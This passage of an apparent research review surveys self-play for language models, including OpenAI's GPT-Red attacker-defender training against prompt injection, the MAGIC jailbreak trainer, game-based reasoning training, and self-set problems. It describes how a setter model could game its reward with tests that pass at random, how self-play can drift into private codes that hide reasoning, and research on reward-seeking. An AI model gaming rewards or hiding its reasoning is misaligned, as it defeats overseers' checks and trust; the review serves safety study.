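GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues believe this makes it the largest published run of its kind for safety. They mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions. This is another way to limit drift, since a model that forgot how to do other work would lose reward on those tasks.

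When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender in early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders that resisted different attacks gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weakness. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had not found one attack that worked on every defender. But they give no numbers for the comparison with a single defender, so the size of the effect is unclear.

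Training against a variety of opponents made the main agents in AlphaStar's league more robust to exploiters and GPT-Red's attacker more versatile against defenders. The attackers in the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go did not face such variety, which may be one reason they kept using rings.

Training both sides together also reduced forgetting. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had practiced on. Defenders became most robust when they faced an attacker that was also learning, rather than a frozen model instructed to attack.

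### How robust was the result?

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of its next model, GPT-5.6. To test whether the model had learned more than those specific attacks, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6's success rates on these tests rose above 50%, with a high of 89%.

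GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set people wrote for a public competition in 2025, though the automatic grader wrongly scored one as a success. In an exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red could query each model and refine its attacks. Fewer than 4% of its attempts worked on GPT-5.6, a lower rate than for earlier models.

These are large gains, and the last test is harder than replaying old attacks because GPT-Red could adapt to the model it was attacking. But GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, which had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The defenses in Go also looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against them. A tougher test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

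The attacks became more intricate as training went on, but people could still understand them. Another research team independently discovered one of the more unusual types. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had, although Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find whole classes of attack that it would miss.

### MAGIC: separate models for attack and defense

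*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea on a smaller scale to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. It trains one attacker and one defender in turn, freezing each while the other learns. Some earlier systems used one network for both roles. Wen and colleagues argue that training then pulls the same parameters in opposite directions, because whatever improves the attack weakens the defense.

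An ordinary safety-trained model usually refused to play the attacker, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples that covered 20 ways of rewording a request. During reinforcement learning, half the requests were harmful and half harmless. The defender lost reward for refusing harmless ones, so it could not succeed by refusing everything. Both models also had a KL penalty. The researchers report that the defender resisted more attacks without becoming less helpful, and that the attacker learned to combine strategies in ways absent from its examples.

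They also prove a result about what perfect training would achieve. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the defender only has to respond well to the attacks that the attacker actually uses. It could respond terribly to some other request and never lose reward for it, much as KataGo could misjudge large rings because its copies never attacked them. Wen and colleagues instead require the defender's policy $\pi_D$ to be a best response to every possible request $y_A$:

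$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y_A) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D}\left[r_D(y_A, y_D)\right] \quad \text{for all } y_A.$$

Here $y_D$ is the defender's answer and $r_D$ is its reward. An answer counts as safe if its reward is at least zero. If the defender can always give a safe answer, such as a refusal, its best answer also has a reward of at least zero, so it never gives an unsafe answer at this equilibrium.

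The proof has little bearing on a real model, because training covers only a tiny share of possible requests. It also defines "safe" by the reward, which comes from another language model that can make mistakes. MAGIC's attacker faces a single defender at a time, the arrangement in which OpenAI saw attackers become repetitive. The 20 kinds of example may offset this by giving the attacker more variety at the start.

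### Simple games as reasoning practice

Other researchers use self-play to improve language models' general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and was rewarded only for the result.

The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to only 39.7%.

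Training only on Kuhn poker raised the score to 43.4%, so the two other games added little. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason step by step gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved by 1.4. Some of the larger gains may therefore have come from raw models learning to work through a problem before answering, which the other models could already do.

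Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. Training against a fixed language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first and then levelled off, and it improved reasoning less than self-play did. The win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent. A model that was getting better at the games would also win more often, so the reasoning scores are better evidence. The 51–52% win rate against the model's own recent versions doesn't prove steady progress either, because a learner can keep beating those versions while cycling through the same strategies.

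### Many games, one opponent

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and added them to SPIRAL's three. They varied the rules, board sizes and the way positions appear in text to make 336 variants. To check that each game's code matched its description, they had a second model write its own version from the same description, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results.

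The student model first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The larger model was not learning from these games, so this stage was not self-play training. The student then improved by playing against itself. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

| Student model | At the start | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
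| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Imitation worked better with a wider range of games. With the same number of recorded games, the smallest model averaged 59.1% after learning from 4 families of games and 63.5% after learning from 23.

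Having so many games made self-play harder to train. A model that wins after moving first may have had an easier job than one that wins after moving second, so SPIRAL subtracts the average result for each game and side from the reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, winning as that player counts as only 0.6. This average is unreliable for a game that the model has rarely played. Li and colleagues therefore combine $\bar y$, the average of the other recent results for the same game and side, with $m$, a prediction based on similar games. The amount to subtract is

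$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa},$$

where $K$ is the number of those other results and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the prediction. With both equal to 4, an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. On the same games, SPIRAL's method was unstable and left two of the four models slightly worse than before self-play.

GameSmith trained its models on more games, but each model still played only itself, so the results don't show whether a league would have improved reasoning further.

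### One model sets problems and the other solves them

Many tasks for language models have no natural opponent, but researchers can create one by having a model set problems for itself. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one small Llama model plays both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver is trained to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it.

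Self-play improved the model nearly as much as reinforcement learning on a ready-made set of instructions did. On a test of instruction-following, the self-play model's answers beat the original model's 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on those instructions. Ties don't count as wins, so the original model would beat itself only about a third of the time.

The Challenger's requests stayed readable but became less like anything a person would need. After 500 rounds, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters with only a 12-liter scuba tank of air. By 1,500, the request was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

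Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, kept the problems closer to real work. Their model received real software projects and inserted bugs into them, then tried to repair the bugs in its other role. Tests specified what the repaired program had to do. The setter's reward depended on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded:

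$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails basic checks,} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The setter therefore did best with bugs that were hard but not impossible. If the solver repaired two of eight copies, the setter earned 0.55.

After training, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model trained on human descriptions and tests for the same projects. It also did better than a model that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs, which suggests that a changing supply of problems helped.

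Competition between setter and solver added little. When the researchers rewarded the setter only for producing valid bugs, whatever their difficulty, the final model was almost as good. The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When simply asked to insert a bug, the setter tended to make trivial one-line changes. The model learned more when the setter had to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history.

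### Why a clever setter can stop teaching

In Go, both players must follow the same rules, so a player can win more only by playing better. A problem-setter, however, partly writes the rules, and Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable one could earn the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem and each has a probability $p$ of success. With the reward above, a valid problem earns the setter an average of

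$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8.$$

The last term is the reward lost when all eight attempts at a problem happen to fail. This average is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the setter is rewarded most for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, regardless of what makes them that hard.

The setter could most easily arrange this with a test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result each time would not prevent this, because the result could still depend on the exact text of the solution in a way that looks random. If the setter could not change the tests, it could put random failures into the program itself and make the code too obscure for anyone to find them. In each case, further training is useless because the solver has nothing to improve.

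A setter with fewer options could still get stuck on one narrow kind of problem. It might set long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improved. The solver would never run out of problems, but it would learn only multiplication. Chaining ordinary tasks would work the same way, since the setter could lengthen the chain to keep the difficulty constant. Getting stuck like this is a more extreme version of what happened to GPT-Red's attacker when it had only one defender.

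The argument is about what an ideal setter could do, not what Wei and colleagues' model did in its 150 training steps. Wei and colleagues suggest that even a very intelligent setter might not find these strategies if it didn't understand its situation. Vague instructions caused the trivial bugs, which were a milder failure.

They propose two main remedies. One is to base problems on large, varied collections of real material, such as software projects or documents. The other is to keep the setter close to its original instructions, which limits how much self-play is useful. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the same theory gives no reason to stop early.

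In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) change the setter's reward instead. Their setter writes an interactive task as a program, along with a hint, and earns the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. A test that passes at random would earn nothing on average, and neither would an impossible task, because no hint could help with either. The reward could still favor a task that amounts to guessing a secret number if the hint revealed the number. The setter also reads documents from a large text collection and keeps a record of earlier tasks, and the researchers found both important. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method scored 5.3 points higher on eight tests than the best alternative with a fixed set of tasks.

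### Does the language drift?

Self-play can change a model's language as well as its performance. Wei and colleagues argue that long self-play without human language would probably not preserve it, even in a model that started from human text. If two copies of a model only need to understand each other, a private code may be more efficient than English. Wei and colleagues compare this to a team of engineers whose acronyms outsiders can't follow. The Hanabi agents that gave hints private meanings are a clear example from games, but they had no human language to begin with.

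*SPIRAL* provides the clearest measurement of a change in language. When Liu and colleagues stopped adjusting rewards for each side's usual result, the model gradually quit writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a bare move, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the adjustment, responses stayed at around 1,300–1,500 characters and scores rose. The model played against a copy of itself in both cases, so the cause was noise in the training signal rather than a lack of variety among opponents.

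GameSmith reports a similar effect without self-play. Training the smallest model to imitate the larger one's moves, with the reasoning removed, lowered its average score from 45.5% to 28.8%. A model can thus carry a habit of giving short answers from narrow games to other tasks, whether it learned the habit by imitation or by trial and error.

*SPIRAL* also includes some evidence that useful reasoning stayed recognizable. When another language model classified samples of the trained model's reasoning, case-by-case reasoning was about equally common in games (72%) and in mathematics (71%). But the classification covered three familiar patterns that the researchers had named, so it could have missed an unfamiliar one.

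In Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues used a KL penalty to stop the Challenger from writing meaningless text that would confuse the Solver. Play still turned into nonsense in some experiments. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this clearly didn't help. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange, and added the rating to both players' rewards. This made the game partly cooperative, and they found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The model still got worse at some requests typical of chatbot users, probably because the Challenger's requests were so orderly.

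Varied opponents might reduce drift if they don't share the model's habits, because a private code is useless with a partner that has never learned it. GPT-Red's attacks worked on models outside its training, and on an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, so they can't have depended only on a code it shared with its training partners. Adding more copies that learn together might not help, though, since populations of Hanabi agents adopted shared conventions of their own.

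Researchers could test how the choice of opponent affects a language model's reasoning by training copies of one model with the same games, rewards and computation, some against themselves and others against frozen models from different developers. They could measure each copy's KL divergence from the original model and ask people to judge whether its reasoning still made sense. Both measures are necessary because a model's wording can change a lot and remain clear, or change slightly in a way that hides what the model is doing.

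### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

Variety may also affect what a model is trying to do. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. It may still behave well; for instance, it might decide not to cheat on a programming test only because it expects the grader to catch it.

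*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to motivate the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test hypotheses like the one about varied training, which researchers have mostly argued about in words.

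A simplified example shows why variety in tasks could matter. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each round adds 1% to the odds of any habit that helped. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets ten increases, which raise its odds by about 10%. A habit that helps on every task gets all 1,000, which multiply its odds by about 21,000. If all the training used the one kind of task on which the trick works, the odds of both would grow equally fast.

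The same reasoning applies to useful general habits, such as checking one's work. It explains why a varied league might produce a generally strong player, but it doesn't establish whether a language model will learn the general strategy its developers want.

Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test of four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement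 learning doesn't always have this effect.

Neither experiment varied the opponents. The hypothesis is about varied training, and a population of opponents may or may not provide the right kind of variety. Ten opponents might add little variety if the model can earn reward against all of them in the same way. A problem-setter that invents thousands of tasks might add much more, and could encourage reward-seeking even while making the model more capable.

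### Which lessons from games apply

The best-supported lesson is that training against an opponent that keeps learning usually works better than training against a fixed one. SPIRAL's models improved more at reasoning this way, and OpenAI's defenders gained more robustness. Early evidence from GPT-Red also suggests that training against a single opponent encourages a narrow strategy.

It is less clear how much protection a population provides. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of two final models given the same amount of training, one with attacks from a single defender and the other with attacks from many. Because the rules of Go are fixed, a long enough search might eventually cover the positions that matter for KataGo. But developers keep giving language models new tools and new kinds of work, each of which creates situations that earlier attackers never explored.

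The idea that self-play will make language models as strange as some game-playing agents is still conjecture. Most of these training runs were short, and they began with human text and often returned to human material during training. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and moved beyond human joseki after tens of hours and millions of complete games of self-play, whereas SPIRAL's models trained for 400 steps on simple games.
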